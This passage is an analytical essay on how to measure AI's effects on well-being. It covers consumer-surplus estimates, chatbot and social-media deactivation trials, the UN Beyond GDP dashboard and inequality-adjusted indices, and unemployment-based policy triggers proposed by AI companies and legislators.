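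GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) is a proposal to include the value people get from free goods in national accounts. Analysts assign a free good a price based on how much money people would accept to give it up. For a new good, they also estimate how much growth the official figures miss by leaving it out. In an economy producing $30 trillion a year, a $56 billion rise in the consumer surplus from free services would add roughly 0.19 percentage points to growth.

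Adding this surplus to GDP can count some benefits twice. Nearly half of the respondents use AI for work, and they value it more than other users do. If a bookkeeper wants $200 to give up a chatbot because it helps them finish more accounts, the value of those extra accounts is already in GDP. The surplus also omits losses from AI. A translator who has lost $2,000 a month in commissions might still want $100 to give up a chatbot, and the survey would record only the $100. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study is not a full welfare analysis and list digital addiction and loss of expertise among the things it excludes.

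### Paying people to leave Facebook

The best-known test of whether such payments track well-being is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a random group of the users who would accept $102 or less to deactivate.

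People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news but held less polarised political views. Their subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small gain, and they continued to use Facebook much less after the payments stopped.

The British government values one WELLBY at £13,000. If the 0.09 SD gain from four weeks off Facebook applied fully to life satisfaction, with a standard deviation of two points, it would be 0.18 points for four weeks, or 0.014 WELLBYs, worth about £180 per person. The typical user valued four weeks of Facebook at around $100, but this calculation implies that using it caused a loss larger than that.

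Habit is one explanation. People may reach for Facebook without enjoying it much and overestimate how badly they would miss it. Two findings support this. People used Facebook less once they were free to return, and they asked for less money to leave again. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual methods may overstate consumer surplus. But the second valuation was still well above zero, so four weeks away did not persuade most people that Facebook was worthless to them.

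Social pressure is another possible explanation. Suppose ten friends make all their plans on Facebook, and each would want $100 to quit while the others stayed. If all ten quit together, they would make plans some other way, and each might want only $20. Adding up their separate answers gives $1,000, but the group's loss would be $200. The same problem could affect AI, for example if job applicants each use it because the others do, and multiplying one user's answer by the number of users would then be misleading. Social pressure cannot explain the whole Facebook result, though, because the participants felt better even though they quit while others stayed.

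The well-being measure could also be at fault. People may want to keep up with the news or with distant relatives even if it makes their days slightly worse, and a mood questionnaire doesn't measure what they value about it. Because participants knew which group they were in, some may have reported the improvement they expected. There are also doubts about whether happiness scales are comparable at all.

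Both measures may also be right about different people. The trial left out anyone who wanted more than $102 to stop using Facebook, and those people raise the average valuation most. They may also be the users who would have felt worse without Facebook. To find out, researchers would have to pay a few people much larger sums, which would be expensive but not difficult.

### Trials that add or remove a chatbot

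*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large trial of chatbots and well-being, run jointly by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

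Across the nine combinations, people ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible explanations. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But they chose how long to use it, and although the analysis adjusts for loneliness at the start, someone whose month went badly may have talked to the chatbot more as a result.

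Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the Facebook design in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group. Its members saw more people face to face, felt better supported, and spent no more time working than the others. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of a chatbot. Mood and broader psychological well-being did not change. Two weeks after the end, members of the 14-day group were still 0.16 SD less lonely, and now also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives.

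There are reasons to treat the loneliness result as provisional. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one they found, and the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.03). About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the 14-day group. The 14-day group also earned an $80 bonus for complying, while the others got less than $6.

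The trial was open only to people who would quit AI for $40 a week, or about $173 a month, a restriction similar to the one in the Facebook trial. Few of the survey users who turned down $500 a month would have qualified, and those users account for nearly half of the measured surplus. The trial and the survey can therefore both be accurate. For example, quitting may benefit someone who asks a chatbot for recipes but not someone who relies on it to run a business.

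A third approach is to measure how people spend their time. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used records of Americans' internet browsing and found that ChatGPT made online chores more efficient. It also suggests that ChatGPT freed time for leisure. Asking a chatbot instead of calling an uncle is a gain if the measure is time saved, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the call had value too.

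A British experiment offers the most direct evidence that people can want a product without benefiting from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to make it act more or less eager for a relationship with the user. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the person, while the coldest were formal. A representative sample of 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

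At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Over the same weeks, people grew sadder about conversations ending, more so with the warm versions, and those who had talked to a warm version were more interested in future AI companionship. About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more than the cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month, and the two did not differ in their effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being.

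If a survey had asked these participants how much they would need to be paid to give up their chatbot, users of the warm version might well have named a higher price, and an economist would have recorded a larger consumer surplus. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that people's choices are weak evidence of their welfare when an AI system helps create the wants it satisfies. Kirk and colleagues' trial shows this on a small scale, though with short daily conversations and a much weaker model than people use now. The trial also gives AI companies a reason not to judge their products by user ratings of single conversations, since the warm version's early lead mostly wore off.

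Results also depend on what the software is for. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several universities, in which students who used an AI system built to support mental health became less lonely slightly faster than the control group and felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging. By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and found that sustained companionship with them predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. That study was not an experiment, so unhappy people may just be more likely to keep an AI companion.

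| Trial | What differed between groups | Loneliness | Mood and wider well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and topic | Slightly lower in all groups, with no chatbot-free group | Not a main outcome |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot | No difference | Mood slightly better just after talking to a warm chatbot, a gain that faded; no difference in wider well-being |
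| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 0.10 SD lower after 14 days | No difference |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Mental-health AI or none | Fell slightly faster with the AI | Some gain in positive mood |

General chatbots have so far had little lasting effect on mood, good or bad, over periods of two to four weeks. If willingness to pay and mood measured the same thing, this would be hard to reconcile with users valuing the product at an average of $124.50 a month. It is easier to reconcile with the median user's value of $11 a month, because a service worth that amount should not be expected to change anyone's happiness enough for a trial of 625 people to detect.

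### Workers exposed to AI

People who use AI at work may have less choice about it, so the price they would accept to give it up would be a poor measure of how it affects them. Osea Giuntella and other economists used a survey that has followed the same German households for decades to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI between 2000 and 2020. Workplace Insight's *Workplace AI doesn’t appear to be having a negative effect on wellbeing* reports that the 2025 version of their study found no clear harm to mental health or job satisfaction and a possible small improvement in physical health, mainly among workers without a degree.

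The 2023 version of the study, as summarised by IZA, a German institute for labour economics, reported lower life and job satisfaction among exposed workers. The conclusion later changed even though the study covered the same period, which suggests that any effect was small enough to depend on how the researchers measured exposure and set up the comparison. The data also end two years before ChatGPT's release, so they cover industrial and predictive AI and offer little evidence of how office workers feel now.

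Newer surveys disagree about whether AI at work is associated with higher or lower life satisfaction. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* analysed more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries and found slightly lower financial security and life satisfaction among those exposed to AI at work (an association of −0.07). In the United States, *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* found that people who used AI for more tasks were more satisfied with their lives, by about 0.1 SD for each standard deviation of use. The results may differ because the European figure covers AI that employers introduced, sometimes to manage staff, while the American one counts tasks for which people used AI themselves. Neither study was an experiment, and satisfied people with good jobs may take up new tools sooner.

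Most research on AI and well-being has not measured how people feel. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 768 studies of AI's effects on people. The studies most often examined social cohesion, a category that includes misinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power, followed by inequality and employment, then health and income. They least often examined subjective well-being and effects on thinking skills.

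Of the 768 studies, 54 percent were conceptual, meaning that researchers argued about effects without collecting data, and only 28 percent, or about 215, were quantitative. Even among the health studies, two thirds were conceptual. Researchers expected mostly harm in 46 percent of all the studies and mostly benefit in 44 percent. The balance varied by outcome, with 55 percent of studies on income positive and 57 percent of those on inequality negative. These percentages count researchers' expectations and don't measure the size of any effect. If researchers studied income more and inequality less, the overall balance would look more optimistic without any new evidence.

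The review's searches stopped at the end of 2024, before any of the chatbot trials above appeared. The review describes a 2024 comparison of 137 countries as the first empirical study of AI and subjective well-being. People in countries that had adopted more AI rated their current lives lower and expected less of the future, which the review attributes to worries about jobs, income and privacy. These countries also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that AI caused the lower ratings and expectations.

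## The United Nations dashboard and the measurement of capabilities

The payment someone would accept to give up a chatbot depends on what they want, and their life-satisfaction score depends on what they expect. Wants and expectations adjust to circumstances, which is a large part of Amartya Sen's case for judging lives by capabilities, meaning what people are really able to do and be. Statisticians have since turned parts of the idea into official indices, and in May 2026 a United Nations expert group proposed 31 indicators for countries to report alongside GDP.

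### Adapting to deprivation

Sen objects to income as a measure of well-being because people differ in what they can do with it. Suppose two neighbours each have $30,000 a year, and one of them uses a wheelchair and spends $8,000 on equipment and accessible transport. An income survey records the same income for both, although the wheelchair user has $8,000 less for everything else.

The objection to reported happiness is that long-deprived people may learn to expect little. Sen's best-known example is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. About 48 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. The widows may have come to regard poor health as normal, or may have been unwilling to complain. In either case, a government that used the survey answers to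 allocate help would have favored the widowers.

Someone who has fully adapted to a bad situation may truthfully report feeling fine, but Sen would still say that this person's life offers too little. If young people are shut out of AI-exposed occupations and a generation grows up without expecting office careers, its life satisfaction might return to normal. A survey would then show no loss, even though its members had fewer careers open to them.

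The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the approach into a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play, and control over one's surroundings. Nussbaum thinks governments owe every citizen a minimum level of each. Sen has declined to fix a list, preferring to leave the choice to public debate. The disagreement matters for measurement because statisticians need a list of capabilities to decide what to measure.

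Critics see a risk of paternalism in judging well-being by a list of capabilities, since an expert can then overrule people who say they are content. The gap in reported satisfaction between rich and poor countries suggests that people adapt only partly to hardship. Adaptation is therefore a good reason to check survey answers against other evidence, but a weak reason to ignore them.

### Two indices and what they count

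The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, was the first widely used statistic to come out of this work. It converts health, schooling and income into scores between 0 and 1:

health = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)

education = average of (mean years of schooling / 15) and (expected years of schooling / 18)

income = (ln income per head − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

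HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Suppose a country has a life expectancy of 78, its adults average 12 years of schooling, its children can expect 16, and its income is $50,000 per head. It scores 0.892 for health, 0.844 for education and 0.939 for income, which gives an HDI of 0.891. Multiplying the scores penalises imbalance, so a country cannot fully make up for poor health with high income.

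If AI raised this country's income by 20 percent and changed nothing else, its HDI would rise only to 0.900. Above $75,000 the income score stays at 1, so even a tenfold rise from there would add nothing. The ceiling reflects a judgement that extra income does little for human development once a country is rich, but it makes the HDI nearly useless for judging an AI boom there.

The HDI also uses national averages, which cannot show whether the same people are ill, badly housed and out of school. The Multidimensional Poverty Index was designed to show this. It measures each household on ten indicators of deprivation. The two health indicators and two education indicators each have a weight of 1/6, and the six living standards indicators each have a weight of 1/18. People count as poor if the weights of their household's deprivations add up to at least 1/3.

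A household without clean cooking fuel, sanitation, safe water, electricity or adequate housing scores 5/18, or 0.28, and does not count as poor. If it also lacks basic possessions such as a radio or a bicycle, it scores 6/18, or 0.33, and counts as poor. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by their average score. If 20 people in 100 are poor and their average score is 0.5, the index is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. Connecting a poor household to the grid lowers the index even if the household still counts as poor.

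Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025), in *Beyond GDP*, propose a similar Multidimensional Well-being Index, which countries would first develop for themselves and later make comparable worldwide. Such an index could help in judging AI by showing whether the same people have several problems at once. If a tenth of adults are out of work, a tenth are lonely and a tenth are in debt, separate averages would be identical whether these were the same ten people in every hundred or thirty different people.

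A more basic objection is that both indices count achievements, not options. They record that someone left school at 14, but not whether they could have stayed. This matters little for the poorest households, because hardly anyone chooses malnutrition or the death of a child. It matters more for decisions about work, study, leisure and family, which people make differently when they have the choice. These are the parts of life AI is most likely to change in rich countries, so the indices are least informative about AI's effects there.

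### The 31 indicators

In September 2024, UN member states agreed to the Pact for the Future, which asked the Secretary-General to convene experts to recommend a "limited number of country-owned and universally applicable indicators" to complement GDP. The resulting UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, a 14-member group co-chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, published *Counting What Counts* in 2026.

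The United Nations dashboard is a set of 31 indicators reported side by side without being combined. Five cover foundational principles (peace, human rights and respect for the planet), 14 cover current well-being, six cover equity and inclusion, and six cover sustainability and resilience. Because close to half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set for 2030, many countries already collect the data for them.

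Eighteen of the indicators relate to the five families of measures. The other 13 cover topics such as conflict deaths, violence, trust, public services, pollution and natural resources.

| Family | Indicators in the dashboard | Data available in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Income and consumption | Disposable household income per head; Gini index of income inequality; poverty rate; wealth share of the richest 1% | Disposable income for 70–80 countries; Gini about every three years |
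| Employment | Labour underutilisation; young people not in work, education or training; women's hourly pay relative to men's; time spent on unpaid care and housework | Underutilisation for 66% of countries; unpaid work for 46%, about every five years |
| Subjective well-being | Life satisfaction; share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day | More than 140 countries a year, from Gallup |
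| Health | Healthy life expectancy; low-birthweight babies; years of life lost to early death | Healthy life expectancy for 95% of countries, up to 2021 |
| Capabilities (nearest matches) | Reading and mathematics proficiency; digital skills; feeling safe walking alone after dark; rural homes within 2 km of an all-season road; Multidimensional Poverty Index | Digital skills for about 50% of countries; safety for 26% |

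None of these indicators measures capability directly. The question about walking after dark comes closest, because it concerns something people could do whether or not they do it. But someone who has got used to a dangerous street may say it feels safe. Living near a road helps only people who can pay for transport. Digital skills are a poor proxy for opportunity in an economy where AI does much of the work that used to require them, and the group wants regular reviews of that indicator.

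Labour underutilisation is a better measure of people's options than the employment rate. Like the broadest US unemployment rate, it counts people who want more work than they have, so someone who happily retires early lowers the employment rate but does not raise underutilisation.

Time spent on unpaid care is harder to interpret, because a parent who chose to stay at home and one who could not afford childcare may report the same hours. Women's relative pay can improve when women lose work, because their average pay rises if the lowest-paid jobs disappear.

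The dashboard has no measure of median income, the labour share, wage levels or job quality, all of which are important for judging whether AI benefited people. Disposable income per head is an average, so readers would have to consult the Gini index as well to see how widely a gain was shared.

### Judging AI with old data

In discussing AI, the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, like Stevenson, points to the decades of stagnant living standards during the Industrial Revolution. The group calls it "myopic" to judge AI's merit by its contribution to GDP alone, because faster productivity growth could come with mass unemployment and new weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres made the same argument when he presented the report to governments, according to the UN transcript.

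The dashboard would be slow to show such a combination. Governments publish GDP every quarter, but the group puts the average lag for several of its indicators at two to four years. In early 2026, the newest figures were from 2014 for the biodiversity index, 2019 for fine particles in city air, 2020 for low-birthweight babies and 2021 for healthy life expectancy. A government using them to judge generative AI would have had only data from before ChatGPT's release. The group wants every indicator updated at least once a year, which would require many countries to run new surveys.

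Faster data would not show what caused a change. The group limited the dashboard to outcomes and left out "enablers" such as technological capacity, to keep it easy to interpret. The dashboard could therefore show loneliness rising and underutilisation falling in a country without showing whether AI contributed to either.

### The missing headline number

A dashboard also cannot show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators improve and others get worse. Livia Bizikova of the International Institute for Sustainable Development warns that too many indicators may limit a dashboard's use to small groups of decision makers and engaged specialists. Lustig told governments that a single number alongside GDP would eventually give a clear summary of progress, but the group could not agree on one and published two illustrations instead.

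One illustration adjusts household disposable income per head for inequality. A country's figure stays the same if its inequality matches that of the world's median country in a base year, rises if the country is more equal, and falls if it is less equal. The group lists several possible inequality measures, including the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it.

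The simplest version, which Sen proposed in 1976, is average income × (1 − Gini). Imagine that AI raises a country's average income from $50,000 to $60,000 while its Gini rises from 0.40 to 0.52:

before: 50,000 × (1 − 0.40) = 30,000

after: 60,000 × (1 − 0.52) = 28,800

Average income has grown by 20 percent, but inequality-adjusted income has fallen by 4 percent, from $30,000 before AI to $28,800 after. The adjusted figure is the average you would get if you repeatedly picked two people at random and recorded the lower of their two incomes. With 20 percent growth in average income, adjusted income rises only if the Gini stays below 0.50.

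A Gini increase of 0.12 would be very large by recent standards, since the US Gini rose by only about 0.02 between 2010 and 2024. Smaller changes can still decide a close case. In the invented economy of 100 adults, output per head rises from 100 to 130 while the Gini rises from 0.18 to about 0.37. Inequality-adjusted income therefore falls slightly, from 82.0 to 81.4, whereas average log utility rose slightly.

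The group's index uses disposable income, which is income after taxes and benefits, so it would rise if a government taxed people who gained from AI to compensate those who lost. An index that used GDP per head would not reflect the compensation unless its Gini coefficient was also based on disposable income.

The other illustration adds health, environmental quality or further dimensions. It starts from inequality-adjusted income and reduces the figure wherever an outcome falls short of a benchmark such as the median. Suppose a country has an inequality-adjusted income of $48,000 per head, its life expectancy is two years below the benchmark, and people value each year of life expectancy at 3 percent of income. The index would be $48,000 × 0.94 = $45,120. The weakness for judging AI is that a country already above the benchmark would apparently get no credit for longer lives, even if AI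 helped to cure many diseases.

### An index for AI

*GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026) uses an inequality-adjusted index to study AI in the G7 countries. The index is GDP per head multiplied by (1 − Gini) and divided by consumer prices, scaled so that 2010 equals 1. Kandasamy reports that the index has lagged behind GDP in all seven countries and the gap has widened since 2022, as AI investment accelerated. Kandasamy does not claim that AI caused this, and proposes the index as a warning signal for regulators.

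The formula causes most of the gap. Kandasamy starts with GDP per head in constant prices, which already excludes inflation, and then divides by consumer prices as well. American consumer prices rose by 24.6 percent between January 2019 and March 2026, which lowers the index by about 20 percent. The American Gini rose from 0.400 to 0.418, which lowers the index by only 3 percent.

Kandasamy defends the second division by arguing that households buy different goods from those the economy produces. That concern is reasonable, but the correction for it is the ratio of consumer prices to output prices, which changes far less than consumer prices alone. Kandasamy had not yet tested a version with a single inflation adjustment. Under the paper's business-as-usual scenario, inflation of 3 percent a year would cut the index by 28 percent between 2024 and 2035 even if inequality and real output stayed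 the same. A regulator who relied on the index would therefore eventually get a warning with or without AI.

### Where the weights come from

Any index with several dimensions needs weights, and the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP describes several ways to set them. Analysts can derive weights from the data, for example by finding the combination of indicators that best accounts for the differences between countries. If four of six indicators closely follow national income, this method gives income most of the weight, even though nobody chose to prioritize it.

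Equal weights, as in the HDI, are transparent but arbitrary, and they imply trade-offs that few people would choose. In the country with an HDI of 0.891, one more year of life expectancy raises the index as much as about $5,700 of extra income per head. In a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, an extra year is worth only $59, about a hundredth as much. The gap arises because a small sum raises a poor country's income score so much, not because the United Nations values life there less.

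Experts or citizens can instead set the weights by deliberation. This makes the value judgements explicit, but the results depend on how organisers frame the questions and whom they invite.

Finally, weights can come from preferences, which analysts infer from people's choices, their answers to direct questions, or the link between their circumstances and their life satisfaction. The group's broader illustration takes this approach. Such weights can be sensitive to analysts' methods. In the Gallup data that Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues analysed, correcting for temporary ups and downs in income more than halves the multiple of income that would make up for unemployment, which would change the weight for job loss.

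Sen's objection also applies to weights based on life-satisfaction data. If people adapt to disability, they will report only a small loss of satisfaction, so the index will give disability a small weight. Weights based on people's choices have the same problem if low expectations shape those choices.

Another option is to rule out some trade-offs. Ruan defines the value of AI by its lasting contribution to people's capabilities and argues that gains elsewhere cannot make up for a shortfall below a critical threshold. On that view, higher output could not offset a loss of basic health or agency. The proposal is conceptual and sets no thresholds, so it cannot yet be applied.

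### The talks at the United Nations

The General Assembly's members began discussing the report on 7 May 2026. Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari, writing shortly before its release, expected the Assembly to act on it in September. Instead, governments received an "elements paper" that month summarising more than 160 submissions. According to the paper, governments disagreed about a headline number, with some wanting none, some a few and some a single index. The talks have since resumed with Spain and Malaysia as co-facilitators, according to a United Nations (2026) update dated 10 November. Their roadmap starts with thematic discussions and leads to negotiations on a resolution, so governments have not yet adopted the dashboard.

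Agreement on the new measures is harder because they could affect access to finance. In the May meeting, the Philippines, speaking for a group of middle-income countries, wanted the measures to influence access to cheap development loans. New Zealand, speaking also for Canada and Australia, did not see this as the measures' main purpose and suggested leaving any refinement of the indicators to the UN Statistical Commission. Pakistan asked how the indicators would be weighed if they affected finance. This question matters because, if access to loans depended on inequality-adjusted income, a government could improve its case by reporting a higher Gini coefficient.

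Some countries have started before a resolution is adopted. IISD reports that Mexico has linked existing data to 21 of the 31 indicators and that the United Kingdom reports on 59 indicators of its own. The expert group wants every government to have a national version by 2027, but Pakistan's delegate thought that date might be too early for the statistics.

### Pricing well-being and budgeting by it

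Britain and New Zealand both consider well-being in decisions about public money, but in different ways. The British Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. A scheme that costs £12,000 per WELLBY passes at the central value but fails at the lowest, so the choice of value can decide which projects go ahead.

Officials could apply the same price to AI. If AI lowered average life satisfaction by 0.1 points among 55 million adults, the loss would be 5.5 million WELLBYs a year, or about £70 billion, which could be compared with the gain in GDP. But the Treasury set the price to compare individual projects, and the estimate would have all the weaknesses of the survey answers, including people's tendency to adapt to their circumstances.

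New Zealand's government introduced a "Wellbeing Budget" in 2019. Ministers who wanted new money had to explain how their proposals would affect several areas of life, and the first budget included a NZ$1.9 billion package for mental health. This approach doesn't require putting a single price on all the effects, but it leaves ministers to decide how much each area counts, so a government could favour whichever indicators supported its existing plans.

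The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP cites New Zealand's and Ireland's budgets and the Dutch government's well-being reports to parliament as evidence that such measures last when they become part of ordinary government business. New Zealand's record only partly supports this. The government elected in 2023 dropped the "Wellbeing Budget" name after five budgets. But in May 2026, New Zealand's delegate told the United Nations that officials still track health, income, housing, the environment and social connection, and use the results in long-term advice to policymakers. In Britain, Treasury guidance has included the price of a WELLBY since 2021 and kept it after the change of government in 2024.

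The indicators have been less stable. The United Nations reports that the pandemic led Britain to revise its indicators and pay more attention to inequality, including the gender pay gap and unpaid care. The revision was reasonable, but a similar one during an AI boom would make it harder to compare life before and after the boom. Bizikova and colleagues found that national statistical offices can assemble much of the data, and that the greatest challenge is getting governments to use it when they decide what to fund.

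## Triggers proposed by AI companies and legislators

A trigger is a threshold on a published indicator that sets off a policy automatically, so a government cannot delay the policy until the figures are more convenient. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and several American politicians proposed triggers for responding to job losses from AI. Congress has not enacted any of them. The best evidence on how such rules work in practice comes from Extended Benefits, a US programme that has lengthened unemployment payments automatically since 1970.

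### Anthropic's three tiers

In its June Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) matches its advice to the US government to the severity of job losses. Its primary trigger is the unemployment rate, because people understand it, governments measure it regularly, and it "directly captures labor market health". A shorter companion, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that if growth and unemployment accelerated together, high unemployment would be the strongest single sign that much of society was missing out on the gains.

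| Unemployment | Situation | Main policies |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Headline figures look normal, but skills lose value faster than workers can adapt | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, partly funded with shares in AI companies; wage insurance; training grants; tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff |
| About 10% | A recession-level shock | Longer unemployment insurance; help for hard-hit industries; basic payments for people whose benefits have run out; rules on how fast firms replace workers |
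| Above historical peaks | Unprecedented unemployment alongside record output | Longer and broader income support; possibly taxes on AI use, a basic income or a public wealth fund |

Wage insurance temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance raises employment enough to pay for itself, and less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. The company concedes that the investment accounts would do little for anyone who loses a job soon, and wants them started early to give them time to grow. The policies in the 5 percent tier don't really need a trigger, since unemployment of about 5 percent is ordinary.

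Anthropic also wants governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, because people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse. But it attaches no threshold or policy to any of these measures, so a collapse in the labour share would not trigger a policy response by itself.

In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues built for the Anthropic Institute, nearly all the gains go to the owners of capital and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. That falls in Anthropic's 10 percent tier, so the response would be longer unemployment insurance and perhaps limits on the pace of displacement. Anthropic discusses new taxes on AI and new forms of redistribution only for higher unemployment. In the variant with fully flexible wages, office workers take deep pay cuts but few are unemployed, so the trigger would probably not fire.

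The top tier is also vague. The highest monthly unemployment rate since the official series began in 1948 was 14.8 percent, in April 2020, but estimates for 1933 are around 25 percent, and a government could reasonably use either as the historical peak. The rate had fallen below 9 percent by August 2020, so a rule without a minimum duration could have started a permanent redistribution scheme in response to a few months of lockdowns. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for labour, and warns that some early measures could do harm in the lasting case by tying income more closely to jobs. The unemployment rate alone cannot show which is happening.

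### Six lost jobs among 100 adults

In the invented economy of 100 adults, six people lost their jobs but just one of them kept looking for work, so unemployment rose only from 4.8 percent (3 of the 63 people in the labour force) to 6.9 percent (4 of 58). If k of the six keep looking, the rate is (3 + k) / (57 + k).

| People still looking, out of six | Unemployed / labour force | Unemployment rate | Nearest Anthropic tier |
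|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 57 | 5.3% | 5% |
| 1 | 4 / 58 | 6.9% | 5% |
| 3 | 6 / 60 | 10.0% | 10% |
| 6 | 9 / 63 | 14.3% | 10%, close to the April 2020 peak |

Every row has 54 people in work, but the unemployment rate is lowest when all six of the others have stopped looking for work, which is probably when they most need help. Anthropic also does not define where one tier ends and the next begins, so at 6.9 percent officials would have to decide whether to act, although a trigger is supposed to settle that in advance.

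Labour force participation would have revealed the problem, since it falls from 63 to 58 percent of adults. The broad American measure of underemployment would have revealed it only for a while, because it excludes anyone who has not looked for work in the past year.

How often an unemployment trigger fails in this way depends on how many people stop looking for work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, 8 percent fewer people have jobs and unemployment rises by about eight percentage points, so nearly everyone who loses work keeps searching and the trigger works well. In the invented economy, most people who lose work stop searching, so the trigger works poorly.

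There is still a good case for keeping unemployment as the main trigger. The US government publishes it every month, using a definition that has changed little in decades. Politicians of both parties already quote it, and they would find it hard to argue that 10 percent unemployment was not a problem. The alternatives can be misleading. Labour force participation falls as a population ages, average wages can rise when firms stop hiring junior workers, and labour's share of income was falling long before ChatGPT.

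The unemployment rate also excludes people who have chosen to work less, as some OpenResearch recipients apparently did. But a trigger based on the employment rate would count them as harmed.

### How Extended Benefits missed downturns

Regular unemployment insurance in the United States usually lasts for up to 26 weeks. Extended Benefits adds more weeks in states where unemployment is high. According to Anthropic, the Extended Benefits triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Sen. Bennet's office (2024) says the extra payments "ramp up slowly and insufficiently", and that helping people through the Great Recession took an act of Congress.

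The reasons are in the programme's rules, which Sen. Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) proposed to rewrite. One trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, the share of the labour force receiving unemployment benefits. The rate must be at least 5 percent and at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. Suppose a state's rate jumps from 2.5 to 6 percent and stays there. By the third year the rate would have to reach 7.2 percent (6 × 1.2) for the state to qualify, so the extra weeks of benefits stop although the rate hasn't fallen. The rule works for a short recession, but if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, the extra weeks would end while unemployment was still high.

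The insured rate also counts only people on regular benefits. If a third of the claimants in that state used up their 26 weeks and no new claimants replaced them, the rate would drop from 6 to 4 percent without anyone finding a job. The invented economy has the same flaw, because people disappear from the count when their situation gets worse. A state also cannot start a new extension within 13 weeks of the last one, even if layoffs resume. The federal government pays only half the cost, which gives states a reason not to make the programme generous.

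The 2025 bill would have removed these rules and had the federal government pay the full cost. It would have added 13 weeks of benefits when the state or national three-month average unemployment rate reached 5.5 percent, with 26 weeks at 6.5 percent, 39 at 7.5 and 52 at 8.5. A separate trigger would have added 13 weeks when the national average rose half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.

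The half-point trigger would catch a sudden slump early but could miss a slow one. In the invented economy, unemployment rises by 2.1 points. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 0.4 points a year, too slow to set off the trigger. Unemployment would cross the 5.5 percent threshold about a third of the way through the rise, and at 6.9 percent the bill would provide 26 extra weeks. But claimants have to be looking for work, so whichever trigger is used, five of the six people who lost their jobs would get nothing from an extension that their layoffs had helped to set off.

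The extra weeks of benefits seem to have worked as intended. Anthropic cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic, which found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. Spending drops sharply when benefits run out. The record of Extended Benefits is therefore weak evidence against automatic rules in general, but it suggests that a rule designed for one kind of downturn can fail in another, and that a government should test a trigger on a slow, lasting rise in unemployment as well as a sudden one.

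### OpenAI's undefined thresholds

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, includes "adaptive safety nets" among its 20 ideas. Governments would first make sure that existing programmes worked at scale. They would then define support, such as cash, training and wage insurance, that expands when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds", according to OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. The support would end once conditions stabilised, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Quartz reports that Congress would not have to pass a new law each time.

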